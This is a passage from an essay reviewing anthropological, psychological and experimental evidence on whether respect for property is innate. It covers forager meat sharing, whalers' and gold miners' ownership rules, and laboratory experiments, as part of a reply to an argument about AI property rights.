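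Upbringing seems to matter most when the partner is absent. That situation also distinguishes property from possession, which fits the mixed views. The researchers found some respect for absent owners in all four groups, so it isn't peculiar to rich countries. But children can learn a rule within five years, and those in all four groups could have learned one from adults who own things.

Nativists such as Stake also claim that humans have a more specific bias in favour of whoever had something first. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello tested this in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic* (2015) with 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine in rural Kenya, who rarely had personal possessions, and 24 German five-year-olds. The children watched silent videos in which one woman played with a ball or necklace and passed it to another woman, who played with it and put it down between them.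 The experimenters then asked the children who owned it.

Among the German five-year-olds, 54 per cent chose the first woman in at least five of the six videos. Only 14 per cent of Kikuyu five-year-olds did, compared with 50 per cent of Kikuyu nine-year-olds. The younger Kikuyu children hadn't misunderstood the videos, since 20 five-year-olds who watched them again five months later correctly identified who had held the ball first in 81 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that the results challenge the idea of an early, innate bias towards first possession.

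The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The difference between the two groups of five-year-olds was barely statistically significant, and the German children's average score was not clearly above chance. A child might also have taken the handover for a gift, which would make the second woman the owner. When a control video showed only one woman handling the object, 91 per cent of Kikuyu five-year-olds said she owned it. Children in both places seem to link having an object with owning it, but they differ in how far they think a past possessor's claim survives after someone else takes over.

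Making a thing may be a more widely recognised basis for owning it than having it first. Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014), in *Ownership Reasoning in Children Across Cultures*, asked 176 children aged three and five, in seven different settings, to settle disputes between two identical dolls. The children were most consistent when one of the dolls had made the object, and less so when one had only touched it first. This fits Locke's theory better than the hawk–dove game, in which any visible difference between the parties can settle the dispute. But the convention view can also explain the result, because work can be as visible as possession.

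### Attachment to one's own things

Researchers test for the endowment effect, the extra value people put on what they own, by offering them swaps. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. People given a free choice picked the two items about equally often, so about half of each group should have wanted to swap. If respect for property grew out of the endowment effect, as Gintis argued, we would expect to find the effect in other apes and in people who live by foraging.

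The ape results are mixed. Sarah Brosnan and colleagues found in 2007 that chimpanzees were reluctant to trade away food they had just received but tended to trade away toys. Other studies, by Brosnan and others, found the same reluctance with food in most great apes, though not in orangutans, and with tools only when the ape could use them to get food immediately. An ape that keeps its food may be attached to possessions, or it may just find it hard to hand over food.

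In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) ran a version of Knetsch's experiment with 91 Hadza adults, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. About half lived near a village that tourists visited, where they sold bows and arrows and bought goods. The others lived in remote camps that tourists seldom reached. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, then made the same choice with lighters. According to the *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), the sessions took place in private, and the items were among the gifts that people expected at the end of a researcher's stay.

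In the remote camps people swapped 53 per cent of the time, as one would expect if they felt no attachment to their items, but near the village they swapped only 25 per cent of the time. Holding the item before choosing made little difference, and neither did seeing a coin toss decide who got what. There had probably been little migration between the camps on opposite sides of the lake, since only 3.8 per cent of social ties crossed between them, so possessive people moving towards the village is unlikely to explain the difference.

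This is strong evidence against a fixed instinct. The two groups belong to the same people and share most of their culture, so genes are unlikely to explain the difference. Some aspect of contact with tourists and markets probably does, but Apicella and colleagues can't tell which, because the villagers' neighbours met trade, new goods, paid work and Western visitors at the same time. The experiment also covered only eight camps, so a few unusual ones could affect the result.

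Nativists have two replies. One, which Apicella and colleagues consider possible, is that the attachment is ancient but Hadza customs suppress it. In a camp where others will demand any surplus, people have little reason to become attached to a second knife. But then the attachment no longer explains much. The remote Hadza own bows, knives and skins, and if they do so without feeling this attachment, ownership doesn't depend on it.

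The other reply is that a polite offer to swap biscuits doesn't threaten anyone. Someone who happily trades a lighter might still be furious if a neighbour snatched it. This experiment didn't test that reaction, which would be better evidence of whether people resent losing what they hold. But Gintis, and Eswaran and Neary, can use this reply less easily, because they had treated the endowment effect as a sign of the evolved feeling.

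### Whether people think property rules could be different

Researchers have also asked people directly whether rules about property are conventions. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began this work in the 1970s with other kinds of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his finding that young children react very differently to one child hitting another than to a child wearing pyjamas to school. The usual test is to ask whether the act would be all right if a teacher allowed it. Children tend to say that the teacher can permit pyjamas but can't make hitting right. They treat stealing like hitting, which seems to count against the view that property rules are conventions.

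The philosopher John Thrasher replies that these studies assume what they need to test. UC Irvine's *Ownership and Convention*, which summarises a talk on his research, points out that the stories already say who owns a thing and who steals it. A child who calls the theft wrong is judging that people shouldn't take an owner's property, which doesn't tell us what makes somebody the owner. Similarly, everyone agrees that breaking a promise is wrong, but that doesn't settle which words count as making one.

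In Thrasher's experiments, adults said that an authority couldn't make taking something right when the story explicitly mentioned stealing and prior ownership. When the story described someone taking fish or strawberries without those words, they tended to say that an authority could. They also accepted that another culture might allow what their own forbids, and thought that ownership depended more on authority than rules against harm did.

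But they didn't accept every rule. They thought nobody could take your hair or skin cells, even with a teacher's permission. They rejected a new rule that took away what someone had already acquired under the old one. They also thought another culture could allow people to take food from whoever had caught it, but only if food was plentiful. Thrasher reads this as support for Hume, since most of the rules are conventional but people won't accept just any rule. The last result seems to conflict with the hawk–dove game, in which scarcity makes the ownership rule more likely to collapse. People may condemn taking most firmly when they would be most tempted to do it.

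The test is less reliable than it once seemed. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025) found that approval by an authority had almost no effect on people's moral judgements, while approval by most of the community made even harmful acts seem more acceptable. Quintelier and Fessler argue in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies* that earlier evidence against a sharp line between moral and conventional rules held up after the experimenters corrected their design. If the line is blurred, whether people call theft a moral or a conventional wrong reveals little about where the rule against it came from. Even a rule that people correctly call conventional can depend on an inborn ability to learn it.

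The cross-cultural results and the Hadza experiment make it hard to defend a fixed instinct that works the same way in everyone. An inborn readiness to learn about ownership is still plausible, and the difference between apes and four-year-olds is some evidence for it. But all the children in these studies grew up among people who own things, and nobody can raise a child under the mirror-image rule to see whether she resists it. The experiments therefore can't show how much of what children believe about ownership is inborn.

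## What hunter-gatherers own and what they must share

Guive Assadi thinks that property is not an innate human value and owes more to the logic of coordination games, because people did not respect private property during the long period when all humans lived by hunting and gathering. His essay on AI property rights relies on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described the sharing of meat among foragers as "socially enforced altruism". Assadi adds that the enforcement included ridicule, ostracism and the occasional murder, by ambush, of skilled hunters who gave too little away. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that foragers "do not really have property rights" and that other foragers will typically murder a good hunter who persists in refusing to share.

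This argument works only if foragers really lack secure property and the foragers anthropologists have met resemble the people among whom human nature evolved. Even then, people might respect property because of some other inborn trait that only humans have.

### What Boehm found

The phrase about altruism comes from Boehm's *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), a study of how small societies stop anyone from dominating them. He was describing large animals, which the hunter is "virtually obliged" to hand over. He thinks foragers insist on this partly because a successful hunter could otherwise use meat to gain power over other men or monopolise the women. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, called the !Kung in older books, a man who has killed something big is supposed to say that he saw nothing much. The people who come to carry the meat then complain that he has dragged them out for a pile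 of bones. One man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they do this because a boastful hunter's pride will some day make him kill somebody.

Most enforcement is mild. People gossip, criticise, mock, ignore a bossy man's orders, stop speaking to him, or move away and leave him behind. In Arctic Canada, a Netsilik man failed to return another family's generosity, and when he left home, that family's children destroyed his store of food. Bands sometimes killed people too, but Boehm mentions ambush when writing about men whom others feared, not men who refused to share meat.

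Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, later counted the reasons for such killings. He surveyed 50 mobile foraging societies of the kind he thinks were typical of the late Ice Age, and found that 24 of them had reports of the group killing someone as a punishment. The 45 reports give these reasons:

| Offence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group, by sorcery, repeated murder or bullying | 21 |
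| Sexual offences | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft | 1 |
| Cheating when sharing meat | 1 |
| Betraying the group, or another shocking act | 4 |
| Not specified | 7 |

These figures don't support the claim that foragers typically murder hunters who won't share. Only one report concerns cheating over meat, and even if all seven unspecified cases did too, the total would be eight out of 45. Some of the bullies may have taken more than their share, and some killings had other economic motives. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, which reproduces parts of an earlier Boehm article, reports that the Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders.

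Hunter-gatherers also punish theft. Boehm looked more closely at ten societies and found that all ten punished it, while only about half punished cheating or lying. This counts against the claim that foragers lack property rights, because people can only steal what someone owns. Some of the thieves may have taken meat that belonged to the whole band, but a band's claim to a carcass is also a kind of property.

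These counts are rough. The records for most societies cover only about a century, many anthropologists stayed for a year or two, and colonial governments discouraged executions, so the true number of killings was probably higher. Many of the reports probably come from stories people told about the past. For the 1999 book, Boehm looked for the most detailed descriptions he could find rather than taking a random sample. He picked the 50 societies because they were mobile foragers of a particular type, so we can't tell from them whether other foragers were equally strict.

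The killings also bear on Bowles and Gintis's question of why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Boehm thinks that punishing does each person very little harm when the whole band acts together. Bands often ask a relative of the offender to kill him, so that no other family has to fear revenge. In *Costs and benefits in hunter-gatherer punishment*, Boehm (2012) suggests that people who take no part often hold back because of how their society is organised, rather than to avoid the effort. If so, foragers may need less selfless anger to enforce their rules than Bowles and Gintis supposed.

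### Why hunters give meat away

Group pressure can't fully explain sharing, because it doesn't explain why the group wants meat shared. One theory is that sharing works as insurance. Suppose a hunter has a one in ten chance of killing a large animal each day. On his own, he has a 12 per cent chance of going twenty days without a kill. If ten such hunters share everything, and their luck is independent, they have the same 12 per cent chance of going just two days without one, since that also takes twenty failed hunts. Each man still eats the same amount on average, but he is much less likely to go hungry for weeks.

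Self-interested people can keep up such an arrangement only if they give less to those who take without giving. There is some evidence that they do. Among the Aché of Paraguay, when illness or injury stopped a man from hunting, his family got more help if they were known for generosity than if they had been well off and stingy. But *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) tested a simple version of the insurance theory on hunters in Tanzania, and the results didn't fit it.

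The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed in 1984 that much sharing is "tolerated theft". Suppose a hunter has 9 units of meat, his neighbour has none, and the benefit each gets is the square root of what he eats. If the neighbour takes 3 units, the hunter loses 0.55 and the neighbour gains 1.73. The neighbour therefore has reason to fight much harder for those 3 units, and the hunter does better to let them go. The same reasoning applies to each further bit of meat until they have 4.5 units each. This sharing doesn't require either man to like the other or expect anything back. Possession matters less here than in the simplest hawk–dove game because one rival wants the resource more than the other.

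James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza, denied that their sharing is a form of exchange. People ask for meat, or expect it without asking, and the hunter can't decently refuse. Sharing it earns him no right to be repaid, and a good hunter may give away more than he receives over his life. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. It resembles tolerated theft, except that the people who ask believe they are entitled to a share.

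But people who have to give when asked may still want to keep things. *Evading Sharing Rules*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an account of an Aboriginal man who told the anthropologist Fred Myers not to give things away so easily. He taught Myers to hide his cigarettes in his socks and claim to have run out, and said he had buried several packets of his own. The same post reports that in one community the formal rules for dividing game covered only about half the cuts, and that people withheld meat from a capable hunter who wasn't doing his share. Even where everyone praised sharing, people could argue about who should get what.

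Kristen Hawkes argued that showing off is another reason for men to hunt animals they will have to give away. A large kill attracts attention, and a man who often provides one becomes a more attractive husband, ally or neighbour, even if smaller and more reliable foods would have fed his own family better. Although a Ju/'hoansi hunter has to pretend that he saw nothing, everyone knows who killed the animal, and Boehm notes that good hunters there win great respect. The joking limits what they can do with that respect.

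Each of these theories may be right about some foods. Ju/'hoansi women often gather plants just for their own families, and neither sex has to share small animals with the whole camp. Large game is unpredictable, too much for one family and hard to hide. All four theories therefore predict that people will share it, but not that they will pool everything they have.

Insurance, tolerated theft and showing off could all occur among people who care only about themselves. Boehm (1999), in *The Natural Selection of Altruistic Traits*, doubts that self-interest fully explains sharing. He points out that the best hunters often share willingly, without any threat, and cites a Mistassini Cree informant in Canada who clearly found it unthinkable to refuse food to a hungry person. He thinks inborn generosity is part of the reason, though he admits that its effects are hard to separate from those of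 praise and punishment.

### What foragers keep

Foragers own their tools, clothes and ornaments, although in many groups it may be hard to refuse a friend who asks for one. They can also own things they have never held. Among the Ju/'hoansi, a kill belongs to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal, even if he stayed in camp that day. Men swap arrows so often that the owner is frequently not the best hunter, which keeps the best hunters from controlling the meat.

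The arrow owner's claim to the meat is property in the sense used here, since everyone recognises it even if he wasn't at the hunt. But he must divide the meat among the households, and people may resent how he does it. He has little more than the right to decide who gets which piece, whereas modern owners can usually use a thing, keep others away from it, give it away and sell it. So Assadi is right that a Ju/'hoansi hunter couldn't keep a whole giraffe as a modern farmer can keep a whole cow, but wrong if he means that the Ju/'hoansi have no rules of ownership.

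The Ju/'hoansi are stricter about honey. Someone who finds a wild bees' nest may mark the tree and come back later, and other people are supposed to leave it alone. The anthropologist Lorna Marshall heard of only one case in which a man took honey from a tree that someone else had marked, and the finder killed him. They also regard certain people as the owners of local resources, which can help those people become leaders.

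Some foragers had much stronger property rights. On the Northwest Coast of North America, where huge numbers of salmon swam up the rivers every year, people lived in permanent villages and stored food for the winter. Among the Kwakiutl of what is now British Columbia, leading families inherited fishing places and berry grounds, along with names, crests and the right to perform particular dances. Below them were commoners and slaves. *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* (Kelly, 2013) has a chapter on such nonegalitarian foragers.

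Strong property rights didn't always go with strong chiefs. Further south, among the Yurok of northern California, individual men owned fishing spots, which they could sell or leave to their heirs. Several men might own shares in one spot and take turns using it. Yet Boehm counts the coastal Yurok as politically egalitarian, because they kept their leaders weak. So people can dislike being bossed about and still let each other own valuable things. Most of Boehm's evidence is about the dislike of being bossed about, but Assadi uses it as if it were about ownership.

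### Whether small bands of equals are typical of the human past

Boehm treats the Kwakiutl and similar societies as rare exceptions. He thinks that until about twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived in small, mobile groups without chiefs. According to The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*, anthropologists developed this picture at a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter.

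Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue against the view that early humans lived in small, mobile, egalitarian groups, and propose that they lived in many different kinds of society. They reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found that peoples without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than that view allows. Recent mobile foragers mostly lived in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, because farmers had taken the better land, so they may tell us little about people who lived before farming and could use that land too.

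Other researchers have also questioned the usual picture. Boyd and Richerson gathered evidence that even mobile foragers held large communal hunts and built shared facilities, which would have needed some rule about who could use them. In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, David Wengrow and David Graeber discuss rich burials from between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago and suggest that Ice Age people deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, perhaps with the seasons.

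The evidence for the earliest period is mostly indirect. Archaeologists have found few clear signs of rank in Africa from between about 130,000 and 12,000 years ago, so Singh and Glowacki argue from diet. People there ate shellfish and other coastal foods, which often support large and unequal groups among recent foragers. Some of them plausibly had strong property rights too, but archaeologists can't tell from old shells who was allowed to gather the shellfish.

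If Singh and Glowacki are right, Assadi can't rule out that some societies like those in which humans evolved accepted property as modern ones do. But their argument also weakens the simplest nativist view, that humans have an instinct for one particular set of property rules. People who lived under many different rules would have gained little from such an instinct. They conclude that human psychology is flexible, which fits the finding that Hadza in remote camps lack the attachment to possessions that Hadza living near tourists show.

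### When a resource is worth defending

In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith used an idea from research on territorial birds to explain why foragers claim some resources and not others. An animal should defend a feeding place only if the benefit of keeping rivals out outweighs the effort. Defence therefore tends to be worthwhile when food is dense, so there is little ground to guard, and predictable, so the food will be there when the defender needs it.

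Suppose two groups each get 1,000 meals a season from their main resource and would lose half of them to outsiders if nobody kept watch. A guard eats 50 meals a season and can watch 2 kilometres.

| | Salmon in a 2 km stretch of river | Antelope in a square 20 km across |
|---|---|---|
| Length to guard | 2 km | 80 km |
| Guards needed | 1 | 40 |
| Meals the guards eat | 50 | 2,000 |
| Meals they save | 500 | 500 |

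The fishers should post a guard and the hunters shouldn't, although both groups depend equally on their food. If the salmon came up that stretch of river only one year in twenty, a permanent guard would save an average of 25 meals a season and still eat 50, so the fishers shouldn't post one either.

Dyson-Hudson and Smith found a similar contrast among neighbouring peoples in the deserts of the western United States. The Owens Valley Paiute, in eastern California, had dense and reliable patches of wild food plants, some of which they irrigated, and their villages defended territories. Many Shoshone groups to the east depended on pine nuts, whose harvest might fail in one place and be plentiful in another. They moved to wherever the nuts were and didn't claim particular areas. The two peoples had similar tools and spoke related languages, so the difference in their food explains the contrast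 better than any difference in their nature.

The same reasoning helps explain why foragers share meat. A dead giraffe stays in one place, but a hunter who kept it for himself would have to guard it against a camp of hungry people armed with poisoned arrows, and most of the meat would rot before his family could eat it.

This is good evidence that property depends on incentives. It also helps explain how very valuable things can have secure owners, even though high value can destroy the ownership rule in the hawk–dove game. A salmon run is very valuable, but its owners can easily defend a short stretch of river, so challengers are unlikely to succeed.

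The theory explains why someone would guard a resource, but not why others would respect the claim when no one is guarding it. No one guards a Ju/'hoansi honey tree. The finder relies on other people knowing the rule and recognising his mark, and perhaps also on their fear that he will find out who took the honey. Such a claim depends on a shared norm, which makes it much easier to defend.

### How farming and private property may have arisen together

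Wild wheat becomes a crop only if somebody clears the ground, sows, weeds and waits. Suppose this takes effort worth 2 units of grain and yields 10. A farmer in a band of twenty who share all their food equally would get back half a unit, a net loss of 1.5, but he would gain 8 if the others left the crop to him. Farming therefore needs some form of property. But foragers who lived on scattered wild animals had little use for private claims to food, because they couldn't easily mark out or defend what they claimed.

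Samuel Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi built a model in 2013 to show how people could have escaped from this trap. They assumed that farming was at first no more productive than foraging, because evidence about early crops and tools suggests that it took at least as much work to produce the same food. Their simulated people live in many small groups and either farm or forage. They also follow one of three rules:

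- Sharers divide what they have and give in if someone demands more.
- Bourgeois players keep what they produce and leave other people's products alone.
- Civic players share, and join together to punish anyone who refuses.

People tend to copy those who do well and those in the majority. Groups also compete, and the climate varies as it did in the past.

The simulation had two stable arrangements. In one, people forage and share, and the civic players keep anyone from hoarding, much as in Boehm's bands. In the other, people farm and respect each other's possessions. A lone farmer among sharers loses his crop, and a lone owner among foragers constantly quarrels over food whose ownership is unclear. A group could therefore move from the first arrangement to the second only if enough people started farming and respecting possessions at about the same time, which happened rarely. Once established,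 the second arrangement could last and spread because it is easy to see who owns a field, house or goat. The more stable climate of the last twelve thousand years or so made the change more likely.

This is a large-scale coordination game. In the model, people's habits and what they live on change, but their minds don't. If the model is roughly right, private property in food could spread without any new instinct. But Bowles and Choi built the bourgeois rule into the model, so the simulation shows how the rule could have spread, not how anyone first thought of it.

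Archaeological evidence partly supports this account. In the Near East, people lived in permanent settlements and gathered wild cereals well before they had domesticated crops. At Dhra' in Jordan, they stored grain about 11,300 years ago in separate buildings between the houses. Over the next two thousand years, people in the region increasingly stored food inside their homes, which may mean that households had begun to own it. They may also have wanted to keep it dry or away from mice. The remains of storerooms don't show whether neighbours were allowed to ask for some of the grain.

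In a second paper, from 2019, Bowles and Choi gave more weight to settled foragers who already had private claims to rich wild resources before anyone farmed. That makes the first step easier to explain, and it fits the Northwest Coast, where people owned fishing places but didn't grow their food. The change didn't have to bring chiefs, since according to Boehm, most foragers who took up farming or herding stayed politically egalitarian.

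### From "not innate" to "any rational agent would do it"

Assadi is right that humans aren't born with modern property law, because foragers' rules vary too much and follow the nature of their food too closely. But few nativists claim otherwise, and the forager evidence doesn't rule out inborn feelings about possession. If anything, the mockery and pressure to share suggest that hunters would like to keep more than they do. Boehm doubts that people are naturally very generous outside their families, and he thinks this is why bands preach generosity so insistently. However, the pressure to share is evidence only that hunters want to keep their own meat, which is different from respecting someone else's.

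Assadi also leaves out the possibility, defended by Henrich, that humans evolved a general ability to learn and enforce norms. If so, foragers who ridicule a stingy man are using the same ability as people who condemn a thief. Reading likewise has to be learned, but it depends on language and eyesight, which develop naturally in humans, so we can't assume that every intelligent creature would invent writing.

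Boehm thinks the punishments helped produce the ability to follow norms. People who couldn't control themselves were more likely to end up shunned or dead, so for perhaps the last quarter of a million years selection favoured those with a conscience. By conscience he means a capacity to feel shame and absorb the group's rules, though he thinks it also lets people cheat a little when they can get away with it. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm 2019) adds that once early humans had lethal weapons and lived on large game, people who could persuade others about right and wrong had an advantage. Assadi relies on Boehm for the claim that forager property is weak, but Boehm also believes that enforcing norms changed human nature.

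Boehm argues in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that the first rule was probably against bullying. Apes sometimes gang up on a bully too, but he found no sign that they act as a group against theft. He thinks people added rules against theft later, once they could talk about who had done what and punish offenders together. On this account, respect for property requires a general ability to follow and enforce rules but no instinct of its own. This history is speculative because nobody can observe how conscience evolved. Bands must also have been able to agree on rules to some extent before they could punish anyone for breaking them.

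Assadi could reply that a calculating agent doesn't need a conscience to obey a rule if it can see that others will punish it for disobeying. This is fair, since even a hunter with no sense of shame would have had good reason to hand over the meat. But it also matters which rule the others enforce. Foragers had to coordinate too, and many settled on a rule that let people take food from whoever had plenty. Assadi argues that complex economies can't work that way, and Bowles and Choi's work on farmers supports him, since nobody will sow a field for others to harvest. Even so, this makes secure property likely only where wealth depends on investment and people can tell whose it is, not wherever rational agents have to live together.

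Even if property norms are not innate, the evidence from foragers gives only limited support to the idea that any rational agent would follow them. It gives us some reason to think that an agent without human feelings would obey a property norm if the people around it enforced one, but much less reason to think that a group of such agents would set up and enforce a norm of their own, because everyone who ever lived in a foraging band had a human mind.

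## Whether people respect property when no one enforces it

A foraging band has no police, but its members can still punish a thief. Two kinds of case show how people treat property when there is less enforcement than usual. In one, a group beyond the reach of any court has to make its own rules about who owns what. In the other, a person could take something valuable with little risk that anyone would find out.

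### Whalers

Between about 1750 and 1870, ships from several countries hunted whales in seas where no state could settle disputes. Crews could disagree over who owned a whale that one had harpooned and another had killed. A single whale could be worth $2,000 to $3,000, when an average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, argues that whalers developed their own rules of ownership, and that American whalers settled their disputes for more than a century without help from American courts.

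British whalers off Greenland followed the rule of "fast-fish, loose-fish". A whale belonged to a crew as long as a line joined it to their boat, and once it broke free anyone could take it. The rule suited right whales, which are slow and rarely fight. A harpooned one seldom broke the line, so the crew that had done the hardest work usually kept it. Right whales often sank when they died, forcing the crew to cut the line, and floated up days later. By then the crew might be far away, and the rule let whoever found the carcass use it.

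Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight back, so a crew might have to cut the line to save the boat. They also travel in schools, so some whalers tied the harpoon line to a float, which tired the whale and marked its position while they chased another. Under the Greenland rule, anyone could have taken a whale that was towing a float. Americans who hunted sperm whales tended to follow a different rule, "iron holds the whale". The first crew to harpoon a whale had the right to it, with or without a line, for as long as they kept up the chase. This rule was vaguer, because people can disagree about whether a chase has lapsed. Ellickson thinks whalers put up with the vagueness because the rule rewarded the dangerous first strike.

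Near the Galápagos Islands, when one crew attached a float to a whale and another crew caught it, the two crews split the whale equally. On Cape Cod, whalers shot finback whales from a distance with explosive lances, and the carcasses washed ashore days later. The whaler who had shot the whale owned the carcass but paid a small reward to the person who found it on the beach.

Ellickson believes whalers kept these rules because they were close-knit, meaning they dealt with each other repeatedly, heard about each other's conduct and could do something about it. Most American captains came from a few small ports in New England. Ships that met at sea stopped for hours so the officers could swap news and letters. The community also crossed national borders, and by 1812, 149 men from the island of Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships. Repeated play can sustain cooperation without goodwill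 under these conditions.

The timing of the lawsuits supports this. All five reported American cases about who owned whales at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and at least four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when American whaling was starting to decline. Ellickson suggests that some captains saw the game ending and stopped cooperating, as the theory of repeated games predicts. But he also considers another explanation, that most whales there were a docile species and the Americans may have had trouble switching back to the older rule.

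Ellickson admits that after-the-fact explanations can be too neat. His theory suggests that whalers should have had one rule for each species, but they had one for each fishing ground. *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* (2009) agrees that the customs worked, with few lawsuits and even less violence, but disputes his belief that whalers followed them everywhere. The whalers had also grown up with property, so they were applying a familiar idea to whales, which is easier than inventing it.

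### Gold miners

Many of the people who rushed to California in 1848 and 1849 were strangers to each other, and nearly every miner carried a gun. There was little law, according to *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977). In February 1848, ten days after Mexico signed the treaty giving up the territory, the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. He could hardly have enforced new ones. His soldiers were deserting because they earned $7 a month, while a miner could make about $20 a day.

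There was surprisingly little violence in 1848. Gold land was plentiful, so a miner who found a place crowded could move upstream more easily than he could fight. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave anyone a particular piece of land. In 1849 nearly 40,000 people arrived in San Francisco by boat, and land became scarce. The miners began to hold meetings where they drew a boundary around a district and fixed the size of a claim. The owner had to mark his claim, and one miner wrote on his notice that his was "backed up by shotgun amendments". The owner also had to work the claim regularly. As long as he did both, the other miners would help him keep intruders off, but if he stopped working it, anyone could take it over.

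Force influenced the terms of the agreements as well as their enforcement. Umbeck had copies of nearly 200 of these contracts, and in every one the miners set the terms by majority vote. He points out that they would have fought if they had failed to agree, and that the larger side would have won anyway if all of them could shoot about equally well. On one stretch of river, newcomers outnumbered the men who already had large claims and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The owners had to accept it. In a later paper, *Might Makes Rights* (1981), Umbeck argued more generally that property rests on the ability to keep others out by force, so an agreement has to give each man about as much as he could get by fighting.

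Miners behaved as if their claims were fairly secure. They dug ditches that would take months or years to pay for themselves, and they bought and sold claims, some for thousands of dollars. Congress offered them legal title in 1866, but by 1870 they had taken it up for only about ten claims.

The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright think this picture is too orderly. In *Order Without Law?* (2004), they argue that the rush was a race for a few very rich deposits, and that the miners' codes covered the rights of people who wanted to take over a claim as much as those of its holder. The result was chronic insecurity and a lot of litigation. In *Gold Rush Legacy* (2011), they add that claim jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim. In *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (2005), Clay looks at California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s and asks why people so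 rarely used contracts to reduce the harm from uncertain ownership, even though contracts were available and enforceable in court.

So miners without a government created property, but a weak kind. Their case also shows that a group can design property rules on purpose, which Krier doubted early humans could do. But the miners had an advantage, since they already knew about deeds, juries and majority votes.

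### Groups in the laboratory

The California case happened only once, but an experimenter can start many small societies and count how many develop property. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had people control figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight over it but couldn't talk. When the food lay in patches, whoever reached it first was more likely to win a dispute, though some latecomers still won. When it was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and first arrivals had no such advantage. This is roughly what the hawk–dove game predicts, since people need a rule about ownership only if they would otherwise fight.

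A second series of experiments, by Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson, studies production and trade. In the version that Wilson describes, eight people sit at computers for 67 minutes. Each has a field that produces red and blue items and a house where the right combination of items earns cash. One type of player can earn 30 cents a round alone and another type 26, but if they specialise and trade they can earn 90 and 80. Players can also drag items out of each other's fields and houses for free, but the instructions don't mention this, so they have to discover it.

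Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, found that property emerged in only some groups. In those groups, people saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving players ways to protect their own goods made things worse on average. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which people in three separate villages needed a good they could get only from abroad. Groups that had started without enforced property found it harder to build the relationships this trade required. A group that starts badly can therefore stay that way, as one would expect if mutual theft is also an equilibrium.

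In Kimbrough (2010), *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, anyone could take anything, and in five of six sessions people invented "mutual taking", in which two people trade by each taking what the other has produced. Wilson reports that players in all six sessions discussed treating the fields as open to everyone and the houses as off limits. Kimbrough had used software agents to predict what people would do. The agents returned good for good and bad for bad, and otherwise adjusted their behaviour in whatever direction earned them more. They had matched human players well when the experiment's software protected property, but their predictions failed without that protection. When Kimbrough gave them the convention of mutual taking, they adopted it and matched the humans again. The agents could therefore follow a useful property convention that they had failed to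 invent, although they were crude and, with reciprocity built in, not purely selfish.

*The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) tested Ellickson's theory by having students hunt "whales", which were circles on a screen worth a dollar each. After one player attached a line to a whale, a second player could attach one too, but if both succeeded, each got only 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost.

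Suppose each line has a 75 per cent chance of success, as the first strike on a slow whale did. Someone hunting a whale alone can expect 75 cents. If a rival joins in, each can expect about 33 cents. The rival, who pays 10 cents for the line, therefore expects to gain 23 cents, while the first hunter expects to lose 42 cents. Joining in pays on any single occasion, unless it provokes the others to do the same later.

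Twelve groups of six players took part in the first two versions of the experiment. Six groups hunted slow whales and six hunted fast ones. Only three groups clearly settled on a rule, all of them hunting slow whales. By the end, these three threw an average of 1.8 wasteful lines a round, while the other three slow-whale groups threw 8. In each successful group, someone had proposed a rule soon after the players first met, and the others had agreed to it in the chat room.

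Wilson and colleagues expected groups hunting slow whales to adopt the Greenland rule and groups hunting fast whales to adopt the American one, but the groups with fast whales mostly behaved as if they followed the Greenland rule too. In a later version, groups hunted slow whales first and then fast ones, and according to Wilson, even these groups did not reliably adopt the American rule. He thinks people resent losing what they already hold more than losing what they expected to get, and so find it easier to agree on a rule that protects a whale already attached to someone's line.

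The players also brought moral ideas with them. The instructions never used the word "steal", but across 60 sessions of these experiments, 480 people used it and related words 397 times in the roughly 175,000 words they typed, about fifty times as often as in ordinary American English. But Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* reports that in a similar experiment about copying other people's inventions, nobody called the copying stealing. Only one person objected to it, and he had earlier played under rules that protected his inventions. People seem to apply the idea of theft to a new situation when somebody loses a thing, and to need more experience before they object to copying. As with other experiments on adults, that could be instinct or habit.

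### Lost wallets

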